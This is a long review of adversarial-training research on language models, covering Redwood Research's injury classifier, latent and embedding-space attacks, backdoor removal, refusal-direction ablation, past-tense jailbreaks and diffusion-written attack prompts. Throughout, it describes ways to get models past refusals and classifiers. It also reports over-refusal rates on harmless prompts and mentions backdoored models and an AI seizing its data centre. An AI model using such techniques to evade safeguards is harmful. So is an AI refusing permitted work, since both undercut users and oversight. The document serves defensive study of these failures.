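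Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied many of the contractors, found that people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI and plenty of patience did best. Euphemisms and double negatives didn't fool the classifier. One tactic that worked was to write that a character must press a button to avoid being crushed, and then that time ran out. Another was to describe blood as wine-coloured wetness.

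In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the snippets people had written, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier accepted. Checking a paraphrase takes a person much less time than inventing an attack.

For the third round, the team built a tool to help contractors edit a snippet that already described an injury, lowering its score without removing the injury. The tool used the gradient of the classifier's output to highlight the words with the most influence on the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements from another language model, starting with those that lowered the score most.

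| Training data | Snippets | Labelled as injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

To measure the effect of each attack, Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers, adding the snippets from one more row of the table each time. They removed an ordinary snippet for each one they added, so all four classifiers learned from the same amount of data. Adversarial snippets made up about 11% of the final classifier's training set.

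### Failures on ordinary stories

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the language model's sentences described an injury. The researchers tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The baseline and the final classifier each missed two.

Counting misses doesn't directly give the failure rate of the whole system, because the system keeps trying until the classifier accepts something. A fight scene whose continuations usually get rejected still ends up with a sentence, but few accepted sentences from such scenes appear in a random test. The researchers corrected for this with weights:

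failure rate = Σ wc / Σ w

The sums run over accepted snippets, c is 1 for an injury and 0 otherwise, and w is 1 divided by the share of continuations that the classifier accepts for that prompt. If it accepts a quarter of them, each accepted snippet counts four times.

By this estimate, the baseline classifier reduced the failure rate from 2.4% to 0.003%, and the final classifier reduced it to 0.002%. There were too few misses for this difference to be meaningful. Nearly all the improvement came from ordinary training and a very strict threshold, which blocked any sentence with a score above about 0.2%. All four classifiers also performed about equally well at looser thresholds, which let more injuries through and should make differences between the classifiers easier to see.

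The strict threshold blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences but hardly affected the quality of the stories. People preferred the filtered continuation to an unfiltered one 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, depending on the classifier; 50% would mean no loss in quality. Most stories can continue without an injury, and the language model could generate another continuation if one was blocked. Such a strict threshold might not be practical for tasks where useful answers closely resemble forbidden ones.

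### Time needed to find a failure

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. The table gives the average time contractors needed for one successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Attack | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Training doubled the time in both cases, while the tool cut it by 35 to 40%. An earlier version of the paper reported a tenfold speed-up from the tool, but that figure came from an informal test with one contractor.

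The final classifier also caught most of the snippets that had fooled the earlier ones. Snippets that fooled the final classifier nearly always fooled the earlier ones too, so training had fixed some failures without introducing many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder. A researcher rated the severity of ten snippets per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst one for the baseline mentioned the loss of a character's only hand, while the worst for the final classifier implied that someone's father had died.

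Still, a doubling is a small gain for a project meant to eliminate failures. One person could fool the final classifier several times in an afternoon.

### What Redwood Research later retracted

In September 2022 Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that its original blog post had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much the project had accomplished. The team had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples, and even blatant failures remained.

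One researcher later used the tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The sentence ends in a jumble of words about patrol vehicles and night-time spying, which the researcher built by repeatedly swapping in whichever words lowered the classifier's score most. The classifier scored the sentence at 0.10%, below even the strict threshold. The researcher took about 40 minutes to find it.

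The contractors' attacks had been much less blatant because the instructions rewarded low scores, and the easiest way to get a low score is to hint at an injury. The training data therefore contained many borderline cases and few like the exploding eyes. Redwood Research concluded that contractors should have looked for the worst failures they could find. The team had also retrained the model only once while collecting attacks with the tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks.

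The researchers thought their own choices could explain the weak results, so they did not take the project as evidence that adversarial training can't work. The model was small, and a few thousand attacks may not have been enough for it to learn much.

They also thought they had chosen the wrong kind of task. A classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, which is a capability failure, but the catastrophes that worry them most, such as an AI system taking over the data centre it runs in, require a lot of skill. They proposed counting only vivid descriptions of injuries as failures and training the language model itself not to write them. A weak model would then almost never fail, and one that did would probably understand what it was describing.

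### A better concept or more cases

Redwood Research wrote that much of the classifier's improvement may have come from recognising "telltale signs" of the attacks and becoming more likely to flag text that looked like them. That would be less useful than learning a better concept of injury, or having seen more ways of hiding one.

Some results suggest that the classifier learned something broader. Training it on handwritten and paraphrased attacks made the tool less effective even before the classifier had seen any attacks made with it. But the attacks had a lot in common, because contractors worked with the same definition of injury and the same low-score target each time.

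In a follow-up test, however, with the cutoff at 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although people had labelled most rewrites of this kind as injuries. It must therefore have caught many attacks with scores above 0.2% but far below 50%. These scores aren't reliable probabilities, but the classifier seems to have given the attacks slightly higher scores rather than recognised the injuries in them.

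Pairs of similar sentences could help settle the question. For example, both sentences could describe wine-coloured wetness running down a man's chest, from a wound in one and a spilled glass in the other. A classifier that had learned the signs of an attack would tend to block both, while one with a better concept of injury would block only the first. The paraphrases provided some training of this kind, since most of them turned out to be harmless. But most of the tool-assisted rewrites did contain injuries, so the tool's odd word choices were still a useful clue.

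Researchers could also leave one tactic or one type of injury out of all the adversarial data. If training on metaphors and stab wounds made the classifier better at catching poisonings hidden by misdirection, it would have learned something more general than the cases it was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues did not run either test. Ziegler told Filan that they had probably made little progress against some other attacks.

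### Questions written to fool a model

An earlier paper, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), tested whether human-written attacks help with data from other sources. Workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and marked the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned each worker either to write questions with no model present or to try to fool one of two language models for a bonus of 15 cents per success. Random assignment matters because people who choose to attack a model may write different questions for other reasons.

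The researchers then built three training sets with the same passages and the same number of questions per passage. One contained only questions that had fooled a model called BERT, another contained a random sample of questions from workers trying to fool it, and the third contained ordinary questions. The table shows how often a different model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer on some of the test sets after training on each set of 11,330 questions.

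| Test set | Ordinary questions | Random sample of attempts | Successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions others wrote to fool RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| DROP (also written to fool a model) | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 41.3% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 47.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

Training on adversarial questions improved performance on other adversarial questions but usually hurt it elsewhere. BERT models trained on ordinary questions did significantly better than those trained on adversarial ones on nine of the 12 outside datasets, by more than ten percentage points on six of them.

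The workers' incentives probably explain much of this, since they noticed what the model was good at and avoided it. Successful attacks on BERT included only about a third as many "when" questions as the ordinary set. Samples of the adversarial data also contained more questions that required arithmetic, which may be why scores rose on DROP, a test of numerical reasoning. Choosing only the successful attacks skewed the data further, and in most tests they were worse training data than a random sample of attempts. Adding adversarial questions to a larger ordinary dataset reduced the harm, though on several datasets adding ordinary questions still worked better.

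An adversary that looks only for mistakes therefore changes the mix of training data and also exposes bad rules. This change did not hurt the injury classifier's performance on ordinary text, perhaps because almost 90% of its training data was still ordinary.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that Kaushik and colleagues had stopped too early. If researchers retrain the model after every round, old tricks stop working and people have to find new ones, so over many rounds the attacks should cover more of the task. To make many rounds practical, Wallace's team used only ten passages. Workers wrote sentences about each passage, and the model had to judge whether each sentence followed from the passage.

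The researchers ran 20 rounds, about one a day, and in each round three groups wrote 550 new sentences each. One group wrote without a model, another attacked a model that never changed, and the third attacked a model that the researchers updated after every round. For the final test, researchers wrote about 1,000 sentences on the same passages without trying to fool any particular model.

Training on ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on attacks against the updated model was the most accurate, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The model trained on attacks against the unchanging model scored in between. This supports Redwood Research's later view that they should have updated their classifier more often. People were still much more accurate,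 at 93.2%.

The attacks also weakened a known shortcut in the data. Models for this task often judge that a sentence follows from a passage because it repeats the passage's words. In the ordinary data, 54.2% of sentences that shared more than 90% of their words with the passage followed from it, compared with 41.5% of all sentences. In the data from the updated model, the figures were 47.3% and 45.4%, so word overlap was almost useless as a clue.

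If this had changed which features the model relied on, the model should have done better on HANS, a test designed to detect models that depend on word overlap. But on HANS and on a broader test with text from other sources, the three groups' models performed about as well as one another and as the model they had started from. That starting model had already learned from large ordinary datasets, and some 7,000 sentences about ten passages may have been too few to undo its reliance on word overlap.

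Repeated rounds can therefore also help with new sentences that nobody wrote as attacks. But in this experiment the benefit stopped at the ten passages, and a shortcut that had nearly disappeared from the new data apparently remained in the model.

### After human attackers

These experiments all used small models by today's standards and depended on slow, expensive human work. Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model to write the attacks, although later researchers built effective automated attacks on chat models. Redwood Research moved to simpler tasks in which a program could check for failures, so it could run many more rounds.

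They also wanted to try relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary doesn't have to write a complete input that makes the model fail. A person might be able to tell that a model would misbehave in some situation but not be able to construct a convincing example of it. One version lets the adversary alter the model's internal activations directly.

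## Perturbing a language model's internal activations

In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes a model's activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) instead of its input text. The model then learns to give the right answer despite the change. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of whether this helps with failures that developers have not found.

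### Why attack the activations

Developers have no example of some failures to train on. A backdoor, for instance, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a secret keyword. Developers who don't know the keyword could train on millions of prompts without using it. Searching for it is also harder in text than in pictures, because words can't be adjusted in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can.

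Casper and colleagues reasoned that later layers represent an input more abstractly, so it may be easier to make the model misbehave by changing its activations than by finding the right input. If the keyword works by switching on an internal signal, an adversary can switch on that signal without knowing the keyword.

The adversary can also reach states that no input would produce. This could make training more thorough, since a model that resists every change to its activations within some limit also resists any input whose effect stays within that limit. But some of the training may be wasted on states that never occur. To reduce this risk, the researchers kept the altered activations within the range that ordinary inputs produced. It is also hard to interpret the size of a change to activations or to choose a principled limit.

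### The objective and one training step

Let f be the model's early layers and g the rest. The objective is then

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues, except that the adversary adds δ after the early layers. This adversary is untargeted, meaning it pushes the model away from the right answer without aiming for any particular wrong one.

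Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a target. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The adversary looks for a δ that minimises

−log P(r | x, δ) − log( 1 − P(c | x, δ) )

The first term moves the model towards the harmful answer and the second moves it away from the refusal. The model's own loss swaps the two replies:

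−log P(c | x, δ) − log( 1 − P(r | x, δ) )

Suppose each reply is a single word. If the attacked model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.6, its loss is 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.5. If training changes them to 0.9 and 0.02, the loss falls to about 0.13. The researchers also added a term, calculated on harmless requests without any attack, that rewards helpful answers or penalises departures from the original model's predictions. Without such a term, a model could minimise its loss by refusing everything.

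One training step on Llama 2, a chat model with 32 layers, begins with a batch of harmful requests. The adversary perturbs the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate ℓ2 limit for each layer. It perturbs only the activations for the words of the request, because the attack and the training use different target replies. Projected gradient descent adjusts the perturbations to make the harmful reply more likely. The training algorithm then holds the perturbations fixed and updates the model's weights to make the refusal more likely.

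Giving the adversary a target improved protection. On Llama 3, a newer chat model, training against an untargeted adversary gave similar or slightly worse protection against most jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. It gave much worse protection against two kinds. In one, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. The other, called GCG, adds a string of optimised nonsense to the request.

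### Perturbing the embeddings instead

Continuous adversarial training applies the same idea at an earlier stage. A language model first converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues let the adversary change these embeddings. As *MixAT* (2025) notes, the altered embeddings generally do not correspond to any real word, so this method also doesn't train on text that anyone could type. Unlike the activations in later layers, which combine information from the whole request, an embedding represents one word on its own.

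The main advantage of perturbing activations is that it takes less computation than searching for attacks in text. Xhonneux and colleagues needed ten forward and ten backward passes through the model to construct an attack, compared with 2,565 forward passes for an earlier method that searched in text. The trained models also became more robust to attacks written in text. Robustness didn't improve when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without an adversary, so the perturbations were essential. Researchers are still studying why altered embeddings help against real text, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses the question in simplified transformers.

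However, Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models sometimes responded to the style of a request instead of its content. Most harmful requests in the training data were commands, so the command form became a spurious feature that the models associated with harm. A model that other researchers had trained on text attacks showed the same pattern. It refused a command to tell a story, but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely.

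### Failures that were absent from training

In each experiment, Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in a model and then trained it further on data without the triggers. They compared adversarial changes to the activations, adversarial changes to the input (or to the embeddings, for text) and random changes to the activations. They then tested the models on ordinary data, the backdoors and, for the two classifiers, attacks of a kind not used in training. Because making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy, they varied the size of the changes and compared the best trade-offs between robustness and accuracy that each method achieved.

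The image experiment used a ResNet-50 and 18 of the attacks from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Latent training gave all the best trade-offs. On the researchers' summary measure of the trade-off, its improvement was 68% greater than input-space training's, both for the new attacks and for backdoors triggered by a small patch in the picture. For backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the picture, the advantage was only 1.5%. Input-space training made most of the networks more vulnerable to the new attacks.

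For text classification, they used Redwood Research's injury data and tested the classifier on attacks that contractors had written. Latent training again did better than embedding-space training, but by only about 1% for both the attacks and the backdoors. The advantage was greatest where accuracy and robustness were most evenly balanced, and embedding-space or random perturbations did better at some other points.

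In the third experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 first on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text and then on desirable text alone, using two datasets. On BeaverTails, latent training reduced the model's tendency to produce undesirable text with a smaller loss of performance on desirable text. In the other dataset, the desirable and undesirable texts were probably too similar for any method to separate them. Contrary to what one might expect, embedding-space training removed backdoors better on BeaverTails and latent training removed them better on the other dataset, although the backdoors were identical.

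With some settings, all three methods, including random perturbations, strengthened a backdoor. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no direct way to notice this.

The comparison also somewhat favours latent training, because the researchers chose which layer to attack partly by looking at robust performance. Developers couldn't base that choice on failures they hadn't foreseen. The study shows that latent training can help with such failures, but not that it reliably does so when developers have to choose the settings without seeing those failures first.

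### Backdoors and relearned knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues obtained clearer results with a targeted adversary. They took five language models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword. They then trained these models further, using prompts without the keyword and examples of harmful and harmless replies. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

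On prompts containing one keyword, "SpyL4bb", the average score was −7.0 at first, −1.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.8 after the same fine-tuning with latent attacks. On prompts without the keyword, the two fine-tuning methods gave similar scores, 4.1 without latent attacks and 3.9 with them. Latent attacks improved the results for all five backdoors, while ordinary fine-tuning strengthened one of them.

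This is the section's best evidence of a change that extends beyond the training inputs, because the model behaved differently in a situation that was not in its training. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training can conceal a planted behaviour. But the researchers here knew roughly what the backdoors would make the models do, and gave the adversary harmful text of that kind as a target. A developer might not know what a deceptive model would do given the chance.

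Other experiments tested whether models had really lost unwanted knowledge. The researchers trained a model to forget potentially dangerous facts about biology and computer security, then retrained it repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten text. On average, this restored 75% of the lost performance when the model had been trained to forget without latent attacks, and 60% when it had been trained with them. Latent training made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it was evidently still there. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but don't confirm, their hypothesis that the method removes the parts of the network responsible for harmful behaviour.

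### How refusal changes inside the model

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, looked for this kind of change directly. Earlier work had found that chat models represent refusal largely along one direction in their activations. To find it, researchers average a layer's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and take the difference. They can then remove that direction from any activation x:

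x′ = x − r(r·x)

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. With this component gone, a model often answers requests it would normally refuse.

Abbas and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 2: the original, one trained with embedding attacks and one trained with untargeted latent attacks at layer 4. They paired 100 harmful requests with harmless ones and calculated which directions explained most of the variation in the activation differences between them. The first two directions explained 54% and 20% of the variation in the latent-trained model, or 74% together, compared with 49% and 5% in the original and 44% and 5% in the embedding-trained model. Refusal had therefore become more concentrated after training with latent attacks, although the researchers had expected it to spread over more directions.

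They then removed refusal directions from all three models. The table shows how often each model still refused harmful requests, depending on which model the direction came from.

| Model attacked | Its own direction | The original model's direction | The latent-trained model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-trained | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent-trained | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

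The direction from the latent-trained model was the most effective against all three. This suggests that latent training gave refusal a cleaner representation, which is easier for an attacker with access to the activations to find and remove. The latent-trained model resisted the attack slightly better than the others when all three were attacked with the same direction, but did clearly worse than the embedding-trained model when each was attacked with its own. Abbas and colleagues also describe it as notably worse than the original, but the confidence intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap.

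Latent training therefore changed the model's internal representations, not just its answers to a few attacks. But it changed the representation of refusal. Once the researchers removed that representation, the model stopped refusing about five in six harmful requests, so training had not removed the underlying ability or willingness to answer them. The study covers only one model. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different datasets, so the directions may partly reflect differences in topic and style.

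### Training on statements about character

If training only on refusals mostly changes refusal, training on something broader might change the model's character. In *Latent Personality Alignment* (May 2026), Le, Williams-King and colleagues tried this with 66 short statements based on personality questionnaires. None of the statements describes a harmful request. They trained the model to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the other 21, which expressed traits such as malice or a tendency to flatter. The adversary changed the model's activations to make it give the wrong response.

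The idea comes from viewing a language model as a mixture of characters it can play. On this view, a jailbreak brings out an undesirable character. If training makes a careful, cooperative character hard to dislodge, the model should also refuse harmful requests it never saw in training.

The method lowered Llama 3's average failure rate on six datasets of harmful requests from 6.9% to 2.6%. Training took 11 steps and at most about ten minutes. The researchers also tested the model against jailbreaks. The table shows each attack's success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which it obtained a harmful answer.

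| Attack | Llama 3: before | Llama 3: after | Llama 2: before | Llama 2: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| GCG (optimised nonsense) | 27% | 0% | 40% | 34% |
| AutoPrompt (optimised word choices) | 18% | 0% | 17% | 12% |
| AutoDAN (evolved jailbreak prompts) | 12% | 0% | 7% | 6% |
| PAIR (a language model revises the request) | 25% | 3% | 15% | 11% |
| TAP (the same, with a branching search) | 26% | 6% | 21% | 20% |

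The gains on Llama 2 were small. Stronger training reduced GCG's success rate on the model to 16%, but the model's score on harmless requests also fell, from 0.78 to 0.60.

To test whether the statements' content mattered, Le and colleagues reversed the responses, training the model to agree with the malicious statements and disagree with the careful ones. This made Llama 3 less robust to most attacks than it had been before the training. TAP's success rate rose from 26% to 38%, but the rates for AutoDAN and AutoPrompt rose by only one or two percentage points, and GCG's fell. This is evidence that the statements' content affected how the model handled harmful requests, as one would expect if the training changed the model's disposition.

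Le and colleagues also conclude that training on personality generalises better than training on specific harmful behaviours. Their results on the six datasets don't show this, because they compared the new method only with the untrained model. They give the largest loss of performance as 0.9%, but Llama 3's score on a conversation test fell from 0.794 to 0.734.

### Disposition or readiness to refuse

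A model can produce fewer harmful answers because it has become less inclined to help with harm, or because it refuses more requests of every kind. Researchers can help separate the two by testing the model on harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about a dangerous chemical from someone who wants to store it safely. On 1,000 prompts of this kind, the Llama 3 model trained on personality statements refused 97.3%. Le and colleagues regard this as an improvement because a model trained with Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted method refused 99.6%.

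Both models refused nearly everything in this test. The researchers did not report how often Llama 3 refused before the new training, so it is unclear how much of this the training caused. If the original rate was already 95%, the training hardly changed it, but if it was 50%, the training nearly doubled it, and the lower failure rates may largely reflect a greater readiness to refuse.

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues measured this for another model, Qwen3-8B, in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (July 2026). The model refused 53% of the same set of prompts before training, 66% after training on personality statements and 99% after targeted latent training on harmful requests. These results can't replace the missing figures for Llama 3, because models differ greatly in how often they refuse. The method had also changed slightly, and the main version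 used only undesirable statements, which the model had to reject.

Merzouk and colleagues argue that a general increase in refusals can't explain the gain in safety. If it did, the two trained models should refuse about equally often, since their attack success rates were similarly low. This is a good reason to think personality training is more selective than training on harmful requests, but not to think it changed the model's disposition. The untrained model answered 47% of the harmless prompts, and training made it refuse more than a quarter of those, while attack success on clearly harmful requests fell almost to zero.

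Both changes could occur if training left the model's judgement of how harmful each request is unchanged and only made it refuse at a lower level of apparent harm. Nearly all clearly harmful requests would cross the new threshold, and so would some harmless ones. One way to test this would be to instruct the untrained model to be stricter until it also refused 66% of these prompts, then compare how often attacks succeeded against each model. Merzouk and colleagues did not run this comparison.

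Their other experiments weaken the earlier evidence that the content of the statements drives the effect. Reversed responses, randomly shuffled ones and statements about irrelevant traits such as artistic interests could all eventually produce low attack success rates on Qwen3-8B, but they reduced general performance much more. By the time each alternative had brought attack success on direct requests down to 5%, the main version did at least 19% better on a short knowledge test. The content therefore helps keep the model useful, but a model can become harder to exploit without learning a better character. Some of these models may have lost the ability to give any useful answer, harmful or not.

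The researchers ruled out one simple explanation, that the instructions in the training prompt had taught the model to refuse. Those instructions allowed the model to decline a statement and gave it a refusal sentence to use. When the researchers retrained the model without that part, attack success on direct requests was still only 4%.

They also tried the method on Mistral-7B, which has had much less safety training. After eight steps, attack success fell by 82% on average across direct requests and five jailbreaks. Direct requests still succeeded 33% of the time, down from 79%. These results make it less likely that the method only strengthens an already strong tendency to refuse, although they measured refusals of harmless prompts only on Qwen3-8B.

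In another test, training against attacks on the middle layers reduced attack success much more than training against attacks on the embeddings alone. This result supports the original reason for perturbing activations, that later layers represent more abstract properties of the input, but it does not show which property training changed. Merzouk and colleagues suggest comparing the direction the model uses to reject bad statements with the direction it uses to refuse harmful requests. If the two were nearly the same, the method would look much more like another form of refusal training.

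The targeted method's results on harmful requests fit better with the model becoming more ready to refuse, though the loss of usefulness varies between tests. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their trained Llama 2 still complied with 96% of harmless requests, compared with 98% before. Le and colleagues tested a Llama 2 trained with the same method on a different set of harmless requests, and its score fell from 0.78 to 0.13. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with others on four newer models. It reached the highest safety on three of them, but its balance between safety and usefulness can't be adjusted after training. On the fourth, the paper's own method, which changes activations while the model runs, was about as safe and preserved much more of the model's general performance.

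### Training against many behaviours at once

A targeted adversary usually pushes the model towards one harmful answer for each request. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that this makes training too narrow, because real jailbreaks can also lead a model to role-play, write code or answer in another language. The paper's adversary has no target answer, and instead looks for a set of changes to an early layer that each have a large and different effect on a later layer.

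To do this, it averages the effect of each change over many harmful requests and makes each average a column of a matrix C. It then maximises the nuclear norm of C, the sum of the matrix's singular values. For two changes whose average effects each have size 1, the nuclear norm is about 1.4 if the effects point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. The objective therefore rewards strong effects that don't duplicate one another. Averaging also favours changes that affect different requests in the same way.

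The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all of these changes and to answer harmless ones as the original model would. In the table, the attack hides a harmful request inside a coding task, and the score measures how harmful the answers are (lower is better). "Targeted" means latent training in which the changes push the model towards a fixed harmful answer.

| Model | Harm score: untrained | Harm score: targeted | Harm score: many changes | Harmless prompts refused: untrained | Harmless prompts refused: targeted | Harmless prompts refused: many changes |
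|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 19.9 | 6.3 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.3 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9 | 22.8 | 8.9 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

Targeted training gave little protection against the coding attack, while the new method reduced the harm score by about two-thirds. The training data contained no examples of this attack, so the result is good evidence that the defence generalises to another kind of jailbreak. On Qwen and Llama, the new method also led to far fewer unnecessary refusals than targeted training.

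Still, refusals of harmless prompts roughly doubled on those two models and more than tripled on Mistral. The training data also included other harmless prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, which probably limited the increase, so these rates can't be compared directly with the 97.3% that Le and colleagues found.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of the changes. On Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar changes worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than a single targeted change. They did not test 64 similar changes, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of number. The correct response to every harmful request was still a refusal, so the method teaches the model to refuse in a wider range of internal states. This could prevent many jailbreaks without making the model any less inclined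 to cause harm when no one has made a harmful request.

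## Refusal training tested on rephrased requests

A language model can resist optimised strings of nonsense and still answer a harmful request when it is reworded in the past tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a language model to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 versions of each. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 1% of the direct requests and to at least one reworded version of 88% of them. For R2D2, a model adversarially trained against the GCG attack, the figures were 23% and 98%.

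Newer models had become resistant to older attacks but not to requests rephrased in the past tense. According to one automated judge, nonsense strings optimised on another model worked for 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the later GPT-4o. Rephrasing in the past tense worked for 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

Rephrasing requests in the future tense also worked, but less well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to refuse 53% of requests in the past tense and 5% in the future tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that training data may contain more harmful requests about the future than about the past, or that models treat questions about the past as harmless history.

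The researchers could fix the problem by adding past-tense requests to the refusal training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. When refusals made up 2%, the model refused only 6% of harmless requests, but attacks still succeeded on 24% of harmful ones.

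These models are now old, but *PAST2HARM* (2026) still reports the weakness and attributes it to refusal data written mostly in the present tense.

### Two sources of error

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain such failures by separating two sources of error. Ideally, adversarial training would minimise the worst-case loss averaged over the distribution of all prompts and replies in natural language. In practice, researchers use a fixed set of training prompts. A model can fail because the search for harmful perturbations missed the worst one near a training prompt, or because the training set did not cover the prompts people write.

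Suppose every training prompt is in the present tense, but a tenth of the harmful requests people send are in the past tense. A model might refuse every perturbed version of its training prompts and still answer every past-tense request. Its training loss would look perfect, and a stronger search around the same prompts would not reveal the failure.

Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between optimised strings, which exploit one model's peculiarities and rarely work on others, and natural prompts that tend to precede harmful replies in ordinary text. These natural prompts should work on many models, because the models learned from much of the same text. Crawford and colleagues made a similar distinction for images, between attacks on one network's bugs and attacks on features that networks share.

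### Prompts written by a diffusion model

To cover more of q, Hu and colleagues needed many natural prompts that could lead to a given harmful reply. A diffusion language model can generate these because it learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. Researchers can fix the reply and have the model fill in the prompt, whereas an ordinary language model predicts a reply from a prompt.

They used a diffusion model called LLaDA to write 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours. They tried these prompts on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers for each behaviour, 1,600 in all. The kept prompts then became the starting points for continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the embeddings of the words. The objective of this method, distributional adversarial training, is

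min over θ of E [ max over δ of ( log P(r | x + δ) − log P(c | x + δ) ) ] + λ · KL

Here, r is the harmful reply, c is a refusal and x is a prompt the diffusion model wrote for r. The KL term penalises the model being trained for departing from its original predictions on ordinary conversations.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the loss on diffusion prompts can differ from the loss on real ones:

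| real risk − diffusion risk | ≤ 2Mε

M is the largest absolute value the loss can take, and ε is the average distance between the real distribution of prompts for a harmful reply and the diffusion model's distribution. If ε is 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 0.2M, but an ε of 1 makes the bound uninformative, because two losses between −M and M can never differ by more than 2M. The paper does not measure ε. The theorem also assumes that training uses the diffusion model's prompts unfiltered, while the experiments kept only the 16 most effective of every 1,000, so the theorem supports the general idea more than the particular training set.

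### Results on Llama 3 and Qwen

The test used 100 harmful requests from a different collection, JailbreakBench, and five attacks:

- GCG tests resistance to an optimised string.
- PAIR tests resistance to rewording by another language model.
- Best-of-N tests whether scrambled letters, random capitals and altered characters matter.
- The direct attack repeats the original request to see whether the model ever gives in.
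- The diffusion attack, which the paper calls inpainting, tests prompts written by a diffusion model.

An attack counts as successful if any of its attempts gets a harmful answer. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The last column is the score on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A higher score means the model is more helpful.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
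|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 0.66 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0.46 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 0.44 |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 0.67 |
| *MixAT* with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 0.54 |
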